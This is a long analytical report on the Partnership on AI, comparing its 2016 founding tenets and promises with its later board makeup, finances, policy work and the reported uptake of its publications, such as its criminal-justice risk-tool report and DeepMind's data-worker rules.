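# The Partnership on AI: what it promised in 2016 and what it has achieved

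## What the founders promised in 2016

The Partnership on AI (PAI), in full the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, is a nonprofit in which technology companies work with universities, charities and media organisations on how to develop and use artificial intelligence responsibly. Amazon, Facebook, Google, Google's subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it in New York on 28 September 2016. It convenes working groups, publishes research and recommends practices to companies, but has no legal power over them. More than 100 organisations, which PAI calls partners, had joined by the time the MacArthur Foundation, one of its funders, described it in *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI*.

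At the launch, the founders published eight tenets, which were statements of belief and intent. They also made promises in the press release and in interviews about how PAI would run. Whether PAI did what its founders said it would do is a separate question from whether it changed how the companies behaved. PAI could publish every report it promised while its members ignored them all. A company could also improve its conduct because of a new law rather than because of PAI.

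### The founders and their reasons

The Partnership on AI (2016) said on its launch website that it grew out of informal talks earlier that year among research scientists at the companies. The New York Times had broken the news on 1 September in *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (copy held by Stanford University). According to the newspaper, people in the industry worried that regulators would impose their own rules, so the companies wanted a framework for a "self-policing organization". Their model was the Global Network Initiative, in which companies and nongovernmental organisations work on free expression and privacy.

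Six researchers represented the companies. Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research lab in Redmond, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, were interim co-chairs. The others were Francesca Rossi of IBM, Ralf Herbrich of Amazon, Greg Corrado of Google and Yann LeCun, head of AI research at Facebook.

Most of the founders spoke of trust when explaining their reasons. Herbrich hoped to "improve customer trust and benefit society", and LeCun said that industry researchers took the public's trust very seriously (Parloff, 2016, *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*). Rossi called the work urgent and said it mattered more than competition between the companies. Suleyman wrote on DeepMind's website that AI needed "new models of open collaboration and accountability" (*Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, 2016). Another statement,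 made for both Google and DeepMind, welcomed the chance for AI teams to share best practices. *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) attributed it to Suleyman alone, but PAI now credits Corrado as well.

Horvitz gave the most specific reason in Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, saying that companies were competing hard for slightly better algorithms and research into the social effects had not kept pace. His example was a system that learns from data with hidden biases, which its designers fail to notice until somebody points out a bad decision.

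None of the six gave fear of regulation as a motive in these statements. Horvitz even said that PAI's research might show regulators where rules were appropriate. That does not refute the New York Times, since a company can want both public trust and lighter regulation, and trust may help it get lighter regulation.

Sources disagree about the number of founders, which is five if DeepMind and Google count as one and six if they count separately. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, but DeepMind asked to take part separately, and the press release listed them as "DeepMind/Google" as a compromise. They shared one board seat, which Suleyman held at the launch and Corrado held by January 2017. The two companies still take turns holding it.

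PAI's accounts also differ on whether Apple was a founder. Apple joined on 27 January 2017, four months after the launch, with the title of founding member. PAI explained that Apple had collaborated since before the announcement, in a statement reproduced in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017). By about 2021, the Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* listed Apple among the companies that established PAI in late 2016. The Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*, for its tenth anniversary, went back to five founders and left Apple out.

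### The eight tenets

The founders attached no measure to any tenet, so a reader has to work out what keeping each one would involve.

1. AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". PAI could point to projects that helped people who buy nothing from its members, and companies to products that reach them. The founders promised only to "seek to ensure" this, however, and no result would prove that they had not sought it.
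2. PAI will "educate and listen to the public". It keeps this tenet if it asks outsiders to comment on its work, answers their questions and can show a draft that changed as a result.
3. The founders commit themselves to "open research and dialog" about what AI means for ethics, society, the economy and the law. Anyone can check whether PAI's reports are free to read. For a company the test is harder: it would have to publish what it learns about the harms of its own products.
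4. AI research should be "accountable to a broad range of stakeholders", that is, to the people and groups with an interest in it. Accountability ordinarily requires somebody who can demand an explanation and act on a bad one. A company would keep this tenet by giving outsiders that power. But the sentence begins "We believe", and a company can hold a belief without acting on it.
5. The "business community" will have representation, so that PAI understands the concerns of particular industries. A membership list with banks, hospitals or manufacturers on it would be enough.
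6. The founders will "maximize the benefits and address the potential challenges" of AI, in five ways:
   - They will work to protect "the privacy and security of individuals". A company could show that it collects less personal data or guards it better than before.
   - They will strive to respect "the interests of all parties" whom AI may affect. This would mean consulting those people before a release, among them the workers who label training data, and changing plans when they object.
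   - They will work to keep researchers "socially responsible". PAI could write guidance on when to hold back a risky finding, and laboratories could show that they follow it.
   - They will ensure that AI is "robust, reliable, trustworthy" and operates within secure limits. Companies would have to test their systems, publish the results and withhold a system that failed. PAI builds no such systems and can only recommend how to test them.
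   - They will oppose uses of AI that would violate "international conventions or human rights", and promote safeguards. PAI would keep this by objecting publicly to a particular use, and a company by refusing to build or sell the system.
7. AI systems should be "understandable and interpretable by people". Companies could document how a system works and where it fails, and give reasons for its outputs. Horvitz's example was a doctor who asks why a system rates a patient as likely to return to hospital. He admitted that the ability to explain such judgements was far behind the ability to make them.
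8. The founders will strive for "a culture of cooperation, trust, and openness" among AI scientists and engineers. Rival laboratories that shared records of their failures would be good evidence of it, though nobody could say how much sharing amounts to a culture.

The commitments to open research and to opposing abuses are the most useful for judging the record, because a specific event could show a breach, such as a study that PAI kept secret or silence about a known violation. One can also check whether PAI provides the public consultation promised in the second tenet and the business membership promised in the fifth. Where the founders wrote "seek", "strive" or "working to", they promised effort, and only complete inactivity would clearly break the promise. The clause on robust and reliable systems uses the firm verb "ensuring", but no company can guarantee such a result, so in practice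 one has to judge companies by the care they take.

Even the human rights clause leaves room for interpretation. The founders did not name any weapon, surveillance system or other product they would oppose, or any use they would reject regardless of the safeguards a seller offered. Two members could therefore disagree about whether selling face recognition to the police violates human rights, and both could claim to follow the tenet.

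Lawyers may have influenced this wording. Horvitz told Xconomy that he had felt free to decide for Microsoft, but that other companies seemed to be reviewing the drafts at different levels. He sensed "some legal review going on about the implications of the words for business", but did not think anybody felt by the end that there had been a compromise. This is one participant's impression, given while he was promoting the partnership in the week of its launch. Without the earlier drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether the lawyers removed anything or whether the researchers preferred general language from the start.

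### Who has to keep the tenets, and what happens if they do not

The tenets have hardly changed since 2016, apart from the spelling of "dialogue", but the line that introduces them has changed twice. At the launch it was "The Partnership on AI shares the following tenets". The same words were on the website in April 2017, when Horvitz and Suleyman, in *Partnership on AI*, invited new organisations to join. A year later PAI's first executive director, Terah Lyons, submitted the tenets to a committee of the US Congress, and *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (2018) described them as shared by "Members of the Partnership on AI". By about 2021, the line in the Partnership on AI's *Tenets* had become "Our members believe in and endeavor to uphold the following tenets".

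The later wording is stronger because it places the duty on each member, whereas the original left unclear whether "we" meant the new nonprofit or the companies behind it. It is weaker because members need only endeavour, or try, to fulfil that duty. PAI's current *About Us* page lists a mission, a vision and four values (justice, trust, respect and compassion) but no tenets, although the *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) still refers to "the tenets that guide us".

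On a call with journalists on launch day, Suleyman and Horvitz said that PAI was not a regulator and would not impose sanctions on a company that violated its ethics. Quartz's *Facebook, Google, Amazon, IBM, and Microsoft created a partnership to make AI seem less terrifying* concluded that it was a forum for sharing information and not a self-governing body. The companies had talked about self-policing four weeks earlier, but the partnership they launched did not police its members. Under the present rules in the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, an organisation applies to join, the board approves the application, and a company then makes an annual contribution. The document describes no procedure for disciplining or expelling a partner.

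PAI never promised to enforce its tenets, so the lack of enforcement is not a broken promise. One argument for leaving enforcement out is that competitors may speak more freely about their mistakes in a forum that cannot punish them. Lyons told Congress that the founders had wanted a place for "open critique and reflection". But without enforcement, a company that ignores a tenet risks only its reputation, and only if somebody notices. The remaining pressure comes from partners who can complain or leave, as the digital rights group Access Now later did.

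### The promises about how PAI would run

The launch promises are more concrete than the tenets. In the press release (also available as AmCham Norway's *Industry Leaders Establish Partnership on AI Best Practices*), the founders promised equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate board members. Parloff reported a board of ten, with five seats for the companies. The founders also promised research resources and several years of funding, but they did not disclose the sum, so outsiders cannot check whether the companies paid it in full.

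PAI's members were to publish research "under an open license", which would let others reuse the work as well as read it. The founders also declared that PAI "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies", which did not rule out advising them. Lyons told Congress in 2018 that PAI was not a lobbying organisation but did mean to be "a resource to policymakers", and PAI's later policy work depends on that distinction between lobbying and advising.

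The founders promised that the Partnership on AI (PAI) would be open and independent. Xconomy described the plan as a platform that "deliberates in public". On its launch website, PAI committed only to publishing "much of its discussions, meetings, results, and guidance", which let it choose what to keep private. Horvitz, who worked for one of the companies that would fund PAI, said it would be "fiercely independent". Lyons was later more precise, telling Congress that partners would contribute to PAI's decisions "but never individually dictate" them. By that definition, PAI would still count as independent if the large companies all wanted the same thing and got it.

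PAI now states four goals, but it launched with three: to support best practices, to provide an open platform for discussion, and to advance public understanding of AI. iClarified's *Apple Joins Partnership on AI as Founding Member* (2017) records that the website still listed three when Apple joined. By April 2017 PAI had added a fourth, to find and foster "aspirational efforts in AI for socially benevolent applications", especially ones that universities and companies were neglecting. It had also widened the first goal to include the safety and containment of AI systems, and promised to make sure that participants had the resources to take part fully. This promise matters for civil society groups, such as charities and human rights organisations, because few of them can spare staff for unpaid committee work.

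### The evidence for judging the record

The firmest evidence comes from official records, including PAI's bylaws and its Form 990, the financial return that American nonprofits file each year with the tax authority. These records show how many directors PAI has and how much money it receives and spends, but not who persuaded whom at a meeting. PAI's publications prove that it did the work, but not that anyone used it.

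Adoption, in which a named organisation changes its own practice to follow a recommendation from the Partnership on AI (PAI), comes closer to showing influence. In its anniversary timeline for 2022, PAI reports that Google DeepMind adopted its recommendations on data enrichment, the human work of labelling and checking the data that AI systems learn from. It also reports that Meta cited PAI's publication norms when it released a language model. A citation is much weaker evidence, since Meta could have cited the norms without changing its plans for the release. Reports of adoption also tend to come from PAI or the company concerned, and both benefit from making them. PAI has written that the field now needs evidence that its commitments are "being kept", and it plans an annual report on whether the actions that organisations describe produce results.

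People who took part can describe what happened inside meetings, but they have an interest in how others see it. Horvitz was a PAI director when he recalled that the founders wanted "a deep sense of a democratic process", and he was speaking to the MacArthur Foundation, which had given PAI $2.6 million. Members who resigned in protest have an interest in justifying their resignations.

Outside researchers can avoid that difficulty by measuring what companies disclose about their AI systems. Their scores can show whether a company became more or less open, but not whether PAI was the cause, because laws, competitors and public criticism were influencing the same companies in the same years.

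## Board, money, leadership and policy work

### Who sits on the board

PAI met its promise of an equal board in 2017, when six outside directors joined the six from the companies. PAI dates its start as a "multi-stakeholder organization" to that expansion. The new directors were Dario Amodei of OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit; Subbarao Kambhampati of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence; Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU); Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation; Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley; and the economist Jason Furman.

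It is less clear how long the balance lasted. Lyons told Congress in April 2018 that for-profit and not-for-profit members had equal representation on the board, and mentioned directors from OpenAI and Kambhampati's association. But ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a page of data from PAI's tax returns, lists six company directors for 2018 and only three others, with nobody from OpenAI or Kambhampati's association. The lists may be incomplete, since the one for 2020 omits Rebecca Finlay, who was a director that year. Lyons worked with the board she described, so her account is probably more reliable.

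At the end of 2025 the board had 17 directors. Seven worked for companies: Amazon, Apple, Capital One, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, but the Partnership on AI already counted it as an industry partner in 2020. Another seven came from the ACLU, the Brookings Institution, Brown University, the Ford Foundation, the University of Pretoria, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, and Current AI, which funds AI projects in the public interest.

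The other three directors are borderline cases. Jatin Aythora works for the BBC, a public broadcaster that PAI classed in 2020 as a media partner, separate from industry. Christina Colclough runs The Why Not Lab, a consultancy that advises trade unions. Lama Nachman, long a researcher at Intel, was listed without an employer. If Aythora and Colclough count as non-company members, they and the other non-company directors outnumber the company directors nine to seven, with Nachman left unclassified. If all three count as company members, the companies have a majority of ten to seven. The first count is more natural, because neither the BBC nor a union adviser shares the interests of a large AI developer. On that count, PAI has kept to the purpose of its promise, though 17 seats cannot be divided equally.

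Of the six companies that held board seats in 2017, only IBM no longer had one. Its director, Francesca Rossi, had served since the beginning and was still on the board in 2024. The chair has always come from one of these six companies. Horvitz of Microsoft is listed as chair in every return from 2017 to 2023, and Jerremy Holland, Apple's director of AI research, had taken over by the time of the Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

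The Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, reports 19 voting directors and describes 17 of them as independent. The tax authority counts directors as independent if they take no salary from the charity and have no significant business dealings with it. An Apple or Microsoft employee can meet that test, so the figure does not measure independence from the companies that fund PAI.

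### The growth in partners

Lyons reported more than 50 member organisations in 2018. By the end of 2020 the Partnership on AI (PAI) had 98, in 13 countries: 52 nonprofits, 26 academic bodies, 17 companies and three media organisations. PAI's *Principles to Practice* (2024) reports 128 partners in 16 countries, and its *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) reports more than 150 in over 20 countries by July 2026.

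Companies have always been a minority of the partners, and for years they came from a narrow range of industries. The 17 in 2020 were mostly technology and electronics firms, with a few consultancies and an advertising agency. This did little to fulfil the fifth tenet, on business representation. Lyons had said she wanted to involve healthcare, finance, transport, commerce, manufacturing, telecommunications and media.

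The 2025 list has about two dozen companies, including JPMorganChase, Capital One, Mastercard, the law firm A&O Shearman and Ingka Group, which runs most IKEA shops. PAI also set up a committee that year for businesses that use AI rather than build it. It has therefore kept the tenet for finance and, to a lesser extent, retail. The list still has no hospital group, drug maker, carmaker or telecoms operator, although PAI, in its early programme, expected AI errors to be most dangerous in fields that included medicine and transport.

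### Where the money comes from

ProPublica's data cover every year from 2017 to 2024. PAI's tax returns for 2020 and 2024 also include the previous year's figures, and all four years match ProPublica's data to within two dollars.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.45 | 0.83 | 6.63 |
| 2018 | 10.25 | 2.99 | 13.89 |
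| 2019 | 6.14 | 7.25 | 12.78 |
| 2020 | 7.72 | 8.48 | 12.02 |
| 2021 | 6.02 | 8.48 | 9.56 |
| 2022 | 6.58 | 8.00 | 8.14 |
| 2023 | 6.46 | 8.00 | 6.59 |
| 2024 | 9.02 | 8.37 | 7.24 |

PAI received $17.7 million in its first two years and spent less than $4 million of it. The founding companies and Apple had made multi-year grants, which fits their promise of several years of funding. PAI then ran a deficit for five years in a row, using up more than half of its reserves, before it had a surplus in 2024. Most of the money pays for staff, whose salaries and benefits came to $5.8 million in 2024. PAI employed 28 people that year, down from the 38 reported for 2020 in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023).

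Companies pay PAI membership dues, and foundations make grants. According to PAI's annual report for 2024, 80% of its revenue came from companies, 14% from philanthropy and 6% from other sources. PAI also earned $523,230 that year by subletting office space. For 2025, it reported that 53% came from companies and 47% from philanthropy. A few large gifts can shift one year's figures, especially if a charity records a multi-year grant all at once. The MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society*, for example, lists a $750,000 award in 2025 that will last more than three years.

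PAI's descriptions of its funding don't include a rate for dues. In 2024, companies provided 80% of revenue, or about $7.2 million, and PAI had some 20 company partners. That averages roughly $350,000 each, though start-ups probably pay far less than Microsoft or Google. Some of this money must have been grants on top of dues, because the 2024 return splits PAI's contributions into two amounts, $5,000,000 and $3,378,072, and neither is large enough to include the full $7.2 million.

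The return also shows how much PAI relies on large donors. It includes a test that American charities must pass to prove they have broad support. The charity adds up its contributions over five years and excludes whatever any single donor gave above 2% of its total support, a limit of about $700,000 for PAI. PAI received $33.3 million in contributions from 2020 to 2024 and had to exclude $15.0 million, so donors who exceeded the limit gave at least 45% of the money. PAI still passed, because 52% of its support counted as public and the test requires a third.

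These figures show that the companies have leverage. PAI's net assets at the end of 2024 would have covered about ten months of spending, so losing its corporate income would have forced deep cuts. The figures do not show that any company has used that leverage or that PAI has softened a report to please one. The MacArthur Foundation also had influence, since its employee Sears was vice-chair of the board while it was giving PAI grants. A publication that harmed a paying member's interests would be evidence for Horvitz's claim that PAI would be "fiercely independent".

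### Two leaders

Terah Lyons became executive director in October 2017, after working on AI policy in the Obama White House. She had to turn a fund and a set of tenets into a working organisation. By April 2018 the Partnership had three working groups, covering labour, the fairness and transparency of AI systems, and AI in safety-critical settings. Each had one co-chair from a company and one from a nonprofit, following the board's principle of equal representation.

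Lyons also told Congress that PAI was preparing a "full program of support and capacity-building" for civil society groups. PAI's grants for all purposes totaled $127,500 in 2019, $222,869 in 2020 and zero in 2024. These figures suggest that direct grants never became a large part of its work, though PAI could also have helped the groups in other ways, such as by paying for travel.

PAI announced on 16 December 2020 that Lyons would leave on 31 January 2021. In *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* (2020), she said she was leaving to pursue a new opportunity and "to take time for personal commitments". Horvitz praised her work and announced a global search for a successor. Finlay, a vice-president of the Canadian research institute CIFAR and a PAI director, took over as acting head and became chief executive in October 2021.

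Finlay first renewed PAI's strategy, and PAI adopted a five-year plan in 2021. She has since put more weight on persuading organisations to use PAI's guidance and on informing governments. In her letter for 2024, she described the year's work as "driving impact in practice, policy, and public understanding". In 2025 PAI set up a European steering committee, its first outside the United States, and a standing council of researchers to advise on the independence and rigour of its work. Lyons also wanted PAI to shape industry practice and had a director of policy on her staff, so she and Finlay differ in emphasis.

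### Policy work and the promise not to lobby

PAI reported no lobbying expenditure for 2024. Its tax return for that year has no Schedule C, the form on which a charity must describe any lobbying. Under US tax law, a charity lobbies when it tries to influence legislation, either by giving lawmakers or their staff its view of a particular bill or by urging the public to contact them about one. Nonpartisan research and advice to government agencies about regulations do not count. A charity may do some lobbying as long as it is not a substantial part of its activities.

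The founders said that PAI did not intend to lobby "government or other policymaking bodies". This promise was broader than the legal definition of lobbying, since in ordinary speech people lobby regulators and international organisations as well as legislatures. Lyons kept the promise in both senses when she testified to Congress in 2018. She offered research and expertise and asked Congress to support discussions among diverse groups, but she did not ask for or oppose any bill.

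PAI's policy work has grown a great deal since then. PAI says it entered "the policy sphere" in 2023, when it held its first policy forum in New York, formed a policy steering committee and took the discussion to Bletchley Park, where the British government hosted a summit on AI safety. In 2024 it held another forum, with officials from national governments and the United Nations, briefed policymakers, and published a comparison of eight policy frameworks with recommendations for making their requirements compatible. Its tax return for that year lists "policy recommendations" among its activities.

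In 2025 PAI contributed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. This work falls outside the American definition of lobbying because the act was already law and the code is not a bill. It is harder to reconcile with the founders' wording, because the European Commission is a policymaking body and a contributor to a draft hopes to affect the result. PAI can reply that the drafters invited outside contributions and that giving expert advice differs from pressing for one side's interests. That defence is weaker here than it was in 2018, since the code applies to several of the companies that pay dues to PAI.

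PAI's role at the United Nations in 2026 was smaller than its publicity might suggest. It held its annual partner forum in Geneva that July, alongside the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI governance, but its account of the week mentions no formal part in the UN's proceedings. PAI reports that a recurring argument at the forum was that governments should look harder at existing rules before creating new ones. Companies that want less regulation would welcome that argument, but in the same passage PAI complains that many companies have not formally committed to the UN's principles on business and human rights, and that enforcement is inconsistent even among those that have.

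Under the legal definition of lobbying, the evidence supports PAI's statement that it is not a lobbying organisation. But PAI now tries to influence policy, which is lobbying in the ordinary sense, in ways that its founders' promise gave the public little reason to expect.

### What the public can see

The plan in 2016 was for PAI to deliberate in public and publish much of what happened at its meetings. PAI keeps minutes of its board meetings, but its 2024 tax return does not list them among the documents it makes available. Its tax returns are online, and anyone can see its governing documents, financial statements and other legal filings "upon reasonable request". These show how PAI is organised and what it spends, but not what the directors disagreed about or how they voted.

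PAI publishes summaries of some events. The one from Geneva describes the main arguments but attributes them to "another speaker" or "one organization", so a reader cannot tell whether a company, a charity or an official made each point. Anonymity may help people speak frankly, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the companies' views prevailed, as they could have done if the deliberation had been public.

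PAI concedes in its summary that in-person meetings on AI governance, "including our own", are often too expensive and hard to reach for civil society groups and people from poorer countries.

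## What PAI published and who used it

PAI makes its strongest case for its influence in the timeline it published for its tenth anniversary. It lists work for every year from 2019 to 2025 and names organisations that took it up. According to the timeline, Google DeepMind changed how it hires data workers, 16 organisations reported on how they handle synthetic media (images, sound or video that AI has made or altered), and the White House and five US agencies cited PAI's work. PAI also traces C2PA, a coalition that sets a technical standard for recording where digital content came from, to one of its meetings.

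A citation is weaker evidence than adoption, and a changed outcome, such as better pay for data workers, is the hardest of the three to show.

| Output | Year | Strongest evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Report on risk assessment tools in criminal justice | 2019 | Endorsement by a promoter of such tools |
| Paper against a use of the prison tool PATTERN | 2020 | Publication only |
| AI Incident Database | 2020 | More than 1,000 reports collected |
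| ABOUT ML, on documenting AI systems | 2021 | Three pilots and a White House citation |
| Publication norms | 2021 | Citation by Meta |
| Data enrichment guidelines | 2021 | Adoption by DeepMind |
| Synthetic Media Framework | 2023 | Case studies by 18 supporters |
| Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment | 2023 | Publication; PAI's timeline names no adopter |
| Three reports on AI agents | 2025 | Publication only |

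The table has no changed outcomes because PAI's accounts of this work give no evidence of one.

### Courts and prisons

Many American courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, published in April 2019, set out ten requirements for such tools and found that existing ones largely failed to meet them. PAI's staff and some 30 to 40 partners produced the report, which began as a response to Senate Bill 10, a California law that would have required courts to use the tools when deciding whom to hold before trial.

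One requirement was that the training data measure what the tool is supposed to predict. Arrest records show whom the police arrested, not who committed a crime, so a tool trained on them may overrate the danger from people in heavily policed districts. PAI also wanted outside researchers to be able to examine the data and algorithms, and each score to come with a measure of its uncertainty. Its main recommendation was that no court should detain anyone based on a score alone. The contributors disagreed about whether a better tool could ever justify detention without an individual hearing.

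Alice Xiang, a PAI researcher, told VentureBeat that no available tool met the requirements. But the report named no companies and assessed no jurisdiction, which made it less useful to a county deciding whether to keep its own tool. Arnold Ventures' *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) followed within days. The philanthropy, which had helped introduce pretrial tools, agreed with PAI's principles but still recommended validated tools as a fairer approach, so its endorsement did not commit it to give up any tools. California's voters rejected Senate Bill 10 in a referendum in November 2020. The bail industry had forced that vote to protect its business, so the result is little evidence of PAI's influence either way.

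In 2020 PAI objected to one use of PATTERN, the US Federal Bureau of Prisons' tool for estimating whether a prisoner will reoffend. On 26 March, as COVID-19 spread, Attorney General William Barr told the bureau to consider PATTERN scores when choosing prisoners to move to home confinement, and to give no priority to anyone who scored above "minimum" risk.

PAI's researchers set out their objections in a paper and summarised it in *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used*. The general score predicts any new arrest, including for minor offences, so a prisoner with the lowest risk of violence could still lose priority. PATTERN does not account for illnesses such as diabetes that make COVID-19 more dangerous, and its developers had not tested it on people who went home early in their sentences. It also produced large racial disparities. An earlier version gave the minimum score to 30% of white men but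 only 7% of African American men, according to PAI's *Taking a Stand Against AI Misuse*.

The human rights clause in the tenets calls for this kind of public objection, although PATTERN belonged to the government, not to a company that paid PAI dues. Civil rights groups had rejected this use of PATTERN before PAI did, in a 3 April statement from Upturn (2020).

In its later account of the episode, PAI does not claim that Barr's policy changed. The Justice Department kept PATTERN and reviewed it for the fourth time in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). Keeping it didn't contradict PAI's advice, since PAI had accepted that the tool might be useful for its original purpose, planning programmes to reduce reoffending. But the tool's problems outlasted the pandemic policy. WUNC reported in *Flaws plague a tool meant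 to help low-risk federal prisoners* (2022) that it was still misjudging the risk from some prisoners of colour.

### Guidance for people who build AI

ABOUT ML is PAI's main contribution to the seventh tenet, which calls for AI that people can understand. It asks developers to record, throughout a system's life, where its data came from, what the system is for and where it fails. These records would help the doctor in Horvitz's example learn which patients the system had trained on, but not why it had flagged a particular patient, a problem on which PAI has produced much less.

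Three organisations took part in ABOUT ML pilots: the UN's humanitarian office, the software company Intuit and Biologit, which makes software for monitoring drug safety. PAI published reports on the pilots in 2024, but it does not claim in its timeline or its annual report for that year that any of the three made the new documentation permanent. PAI also says that the "National Security Council" cited ABOUT ML in recommendations to Congress in 2020. It probably means the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress had set up to give such advice.

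The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. PAI launched it in 2020, and a separate nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, later took it over. The public and developers can use it to learn from past failures. It is weaker evidence of the openness among AI scientists that the eighth tenet promised, because most of its material comes from the press rather than from laboratories disclosing their own mistakes.

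In 2021, PAI issued publication norms for research that could be misused. It recommended that researchers describe the possible harms of their work, that laboratories consider those harms early, and that conferences include them in peer review. Meta cited the norms when it released OPT-175B, a large language model, in 2022. Because the norms encourage disclosure as well as caution, the citation does not show that Meta held anything back.

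The Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment covers large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Its recommendations depend on how capable a model is and how openly the developer releases it. A company can withdraw a model that it offers only through its own website, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. In 2024 PAI and GitHub, a platform for sharing code, brought together more than 50 experts to work on safeguards for downloadable models. PAI later examined how far developers document the effects of their models, but its timeline lists no company that changed a release because of the guidance.

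PAI has since turned to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. Its three reports in 2025 covered how to detect agents' failures as they happen, how to govern agents internationally, and what questions policymakers should prepare for. The timeline gives no example of a company using these reports, and its 2026 entries include no further report on agents.

Governments have cited PAI's work more often than companies have reported adopting it. PAI's *2024 Annual Report* links to seven US government documents: three from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and one each from the Department of Labor, the State Department, the aid agency USAID and the telecommunications agency NTIA. Two of the NIST documents were drafts for public comment. The others included a research agenda and a guide to using AI in development work, and none of the seven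 imposed a legal duty on companies. The White House's AI Bill of Rights, which cited ABOUT ML in 2022, was not binding either. These citations are good evidence that officials found PAI's work useful, but PAI does not explain what any agency would have written differently without it.

### Synthetic media and the origin of C2PA

The Synthetic Media Framework has the widest reported use of anything PAI has published. It offers advice for companies that build synthetic media tools, people who make content with them and platforms that distribute that content. It mainly covers consent, telling audiences when AI has made or altered something, and avoiding harmful uses. Ten organisations supported it when it launched in 2023.

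PAI required supporters to write case studies about applying the framework. It says that 16 organisations had "reported on their adoption" by the end of 2024, but its list of the 16 case studies includes one by PAI itself. Google, the technology nonprofit Meedan and Code for Africa supplied the last three case studies. PAI now counts 18 supporters, which matches the number of organisations on the full list, excluding PAI.

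The case studies make companies explain their decisions in public, which serves the eighth tenet's aim of openness. It is less certain that they show companies have adopted the practices. In its annual report, PAI describes the supporters more cautiously, as having explored how the practices "could be applied to real-world use cases". A company could do that by describing a label it had planned anyway. In the same report, OpenAI calls the framework "beneficial" for working out shared problems but mentions no change at OpenAI.

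PAI makes a larger claim about the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose standard lets software attach to a photograph or video a record of who made it and how others have edited it. According to PAI's timeline, members "envisioned" C2PA at the third All Partners Meeting, in London in September 2019, and their conversations inspired its creation.

C2PA (2021) gives a different history in its founding press release, which traces it to two earlier projects and does not mention PAI. One was the Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe, The New York Times and Twitter announced in November 2019. Adobe's *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019) does not mention PAI either. The other was Project Origin, a scheme for authenticating news, which the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, Microsoft and The New York Times set up.

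PAI had a part in Project Origin. Horvitz, who was PAI's chair and a Microsoft scientist, described the project's beginnings in a post for Microsoft (2021). He wrote that he sketched a technical solution after a conversation at Davos in early 2019 and developed it with Microsoft colleagues. He credited a PAI working group with connecting Microsoft to like-minded people at CBC and The New York Times. The post includes a photograph of Horvitz at a PAI meeting with representatives of the other three founders.

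A workshop on AI and disinformation that PAI held in London in May 2019, with the BBC and the human rights group WITNESS, fits this history better than the September meeting. All four founders of Project Origin attended, along with Twitter. *Protecting Public Discourse from AI-Generated Mis/Disinformation* (Leibowicz, Ellis and Gregory, 2019) reports that participants discussed how to signal that news content was genuine, and suggested a future project on standardising ways to confirm its origin. By contrast, PAI's *Co-Creating the Future of Responsible AI*, written soon after the September meeting, covers a panel on media integrity and a contest to detect deepfakes but does not mention provenance or a new coalition.

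The dates are also uncertain. C2PA says Project Origin began in 2019, Horvitz's post puts its launch in 2020, and BBC's *Project Origin* gives 2018, which would be before either London event. The evidence supports a smaller claim than PAI's, that PAI introduced some of the people behind one of C2PA's two parent projects. That is still an achievement for an organisation whose purpose is to bring companies and others together.

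### DeepMind and its data workers

DeepMind's use of the data enrichment guidelines is the best-documented case of adoption. PAI held workshops on the subject in 2020 and published a white paper the next year, arguing that AI developers could improve conditions for the people who label and check their data. DeepMind needed such advice because its existing ethics rules did not fit these workers. Its ethics committee reviewed experiments on volunteers, who must be free to leave. Volunteers' payment cannot depend on completing a task successfully, but data workers earn their money by completing tasks.

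Jindal (2022), in *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer*, described the collaboration for PAI. Staff from PAI and DeepMind drafted new rules, collected comments from researchers, lawyers and security experts, and tried the rules out with two research teams before introducing them across the company. The result was a two-page document with five instructions:

1. Choose a suitable payment model and pay every worker above the local living wage.
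2. Run a small pilot before the full project.
3. Choose workers who suit the task.
4. Give them instructions or training that somebody has checked.
5. Set up clear and regular ways to communicate with them.

DeepMind changed its review process to enforce these rules. A team planning a data project has to submit an application for review by staff from the ethics, legal, security and other departments. The team can argue for an exception to most of the rules, but not to the living wage or the requirement that workers have a way to contact the researchers. DeepMind also banned unexplained mass rejections, in which a client refuses a large batch of finished tasks and often withholds the pay. It decided to use vendors only in regions where workers would receive cash instead of vouchers.

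Some researchers worried about the plan's cost and the extra time it would take. DeepMind's leaders backed it because they expected clear rules to save time and produce better data, so the company had commercial as well as ethical reasons to adopt it.

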